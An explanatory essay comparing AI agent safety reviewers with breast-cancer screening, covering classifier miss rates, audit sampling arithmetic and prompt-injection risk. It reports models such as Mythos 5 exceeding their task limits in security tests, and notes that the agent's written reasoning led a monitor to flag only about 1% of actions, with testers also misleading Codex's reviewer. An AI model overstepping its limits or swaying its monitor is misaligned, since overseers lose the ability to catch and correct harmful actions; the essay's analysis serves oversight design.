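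A second opinion is worth more if the agent cannot influence it. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent might otherwise sway the classifier toward a bad decision. For example, when Anthropic ran a different monitor over the record of the Mythos 5 run from the security-test incidents, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Radiologists who see an AI's wrong all-clear can be misled in much the same way.

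Codex's reviewer does not see the agent's hidden reasoning either, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* says it sees the agent's messages to the user and the output of its tools. Chrome's browser agent has a similar reviewer. According to Google Cloud, that reviewer examines only a summary of each proposed action and can veto the action.

Hiding the reasoning does not remove every shared mistake. Anthropic calculated that in three of the incidents, auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5, 55% of those by Opus 4.7, and only 7% of those by the research model. The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. The agent and its reviewer would therefore have misjudged the setting in a similar way.

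In tests, Codex's reviewer blocked the agent's action in 90.3% of synthetic cases where the agent did more than the user wanted. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user, which resembles Opus 4.7's mistake about permission.

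The classifier's second stage also discards some correct alarms, as the London arbitration pairs did. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The slower second stage reviews those alarms and cuts the false ones to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raises the miss rate.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios. The testers made the scenarios deliberately ambiguous, so this is not an estimate for everyday work. But many of the misses were changes made by editing project files, which the classifier does not check, so a review triggered by disagreement could not have corrected them.

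### How many confident actions to audit

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions random human audits in its accounts of these reviewers. In such an audit, a person checks a random sample of the actions that went ahead without human approval. The audit may come too late to undo a particular mistake, but it can show how often confident actions go wrong.

Without it, a company knows only about the mistakes that someone noticed. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out any dangerous action that everyone overlooked, just as a screening study that counts only screen-detected cancers leaves out the cancers that screening missed.

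The arithmetic is the same as for dismissed mammograms. If *n* randomly chosen audits find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*n* at 99%. Ruling out an error rate of one in 5,000 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 15,000 audits without an error, or 250 hours at a minute per audit. That error rate is close to the one cancer per 5,800 examinations that German radiologists found among those tagged as normal.

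Even a good agent may fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 10,000, half the limit, 15,000 audits have a 78% chance of finding at least one error. At one in 50,000, the chance is still 26%. A single error raises the upper limit on the estimated error rate to about one in 3,200, and the company would then need about 23,700 audits in total, with no second error, to bring it back to one in 5,000.

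These calculations assume that auditors catch every error. If they catch only a share *s* of errors, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 15,000 clean audits would rule out only error rates above about one in 680, and ruling out rates above one in 5,000 would take 110,000 clean audits. Auditors with more time and no queue of requests should catch more, and a company could measure their catch rate by planting known errors in the sample.

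Sampling by severity makes much better use of the auditors' time. Suppose only actions leaving the sandbox can do severe harm, and they make up 7.2% of all actions, as in OpenAI's snapshot. A random sample of 15,000 actions would include about 1,080 of them. The other 13,920 couldn't do severe harm, so auditing only 1,080 actions that leave the sandbox would give the same assurance about severe errors in 18 hours instead of 250.

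The company could also keep the total at 15,000 audits and shift most of them to the riskier actions. The next table shows the largest numbers of errors that would still be plausible under each plan if auditors found none, with a separate 95% limit for each group. It is based on the assumption that a severe error is 1,000 times as bad as a question and a minor error is twice as bad as a question.

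| | Random sample | Sample by severity |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of actions leaving the sandbox | 1,080 | 14,000 |
| Audits of actions inside it | 13,920 | 1,000 |
| Severe errors per 10,000 actions, at most | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Minor errors per 10,000 actions, at most | 2.0 | 28 |
| Cost of both, in questions, at most | About 2,000 | About 210 |

The second plan leaves far more uncertainty about minor errors and still reduces the plausible harm by about nine tenths. But it depends on sorting the actions correctly. The company should sort them by their possible effects rather than by the agent's estimate of the risk, and should audit some apparently harmless actions in case the sorting is wrong.

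Anthropic's search of its test records also supports looking where severe harm is possible. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 15,000 runs would have had only about an even chance of including any of the six, and an auditor would still have had to spot the problem in a record of many hours' work. Looking for signs of internet access was much more efficient. But a targeted search finds only what its designers thought to look for, in the records they chose to include, and Anthropic's first search missed the January incident.

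### Where screening and agents differ

Screening repeats the same judgement on the same kinds of image, so testing an AI on a million old mammograms can show roughly how many cancers will be among those it confidently rates normal. An agent's tasks are open-ended, and its record on old tasks may be a poor guide to the next one. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs of a separate test, for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Such a large change between settings makes a confidence threshold less trustworthy for agents than for mammograms.

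One advantage of open-ended work over breast screening is that software can often recognise a risky action, such as a payment or a deletion, before it happens and send it for approval. In screening, software has no comparable way to pick out the low-scoring mammogram of a woman with an aggressive tumour.

Cancer registries eventually reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. Agents have no equivalent, and the organisations affected by their mistakes may not notice, as happened in the security tests. This makes it harder to know whether an agent's confident actions are safe, and strengthens the case for random audits. But a complete log lets a company re-examine an agent's actions within days, whereas interval cancers take years to appear. A reviewer who knows what to look for can also find any logged action, while some tumours leave no trace on the mammogram.

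The length of an agent's work is mostly a disadvantage. A woman's mammogram leads to one decision about recall, but Opus 4.7 took more than 2,000 actions in one test run. With an error rate of one in 5,000 per action, a run of 2,000 actions has a 33% chance of containing at least one error if the errors are independent, but they often aren't, because an early wrong conclusion can affect everything that follows. Instructions can also lose their effect as a task continues. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the latest message, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A person's approval at the start of a long task is therefore a poor substitute for a check before each consequential step.

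A long run also gives a reviewer more chances to step in. If a classifier blocked a random 7% of actions, a run of 100 harmful actions would almost certainly trigger at least one block. But the blocks may cluster, and the first may come after the damage is done, so Anthropic doubts that auto mode would reliably have prevented harm in the research model's run.

Deliberate manipulation is the difference between breast screening and AI agents that counts most against confidence thresholds. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read, whereas nobody designs a tumour to look normal. Google calls this the primary new threat to browser agents. A low average error rate offers little protection, because the attacker can search for inputs on which an agent is confidently wrong and use them repeatedly.

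Reviewers that do not read the manipulated content are harder to mislead, though their test results need to be interpreted as carefully as audit results. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude models using auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. The 3/*n* rule would limit the success rate to about 0.4% if every attempt were independent, but to about 4% if only the scenarios were. Neither limit covers attacks designed after studying the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. For a payment or a transfer of private data, a person's approval is safer, provided that the software enforces it and the person sees the real details of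 the action rather than the agent's description.
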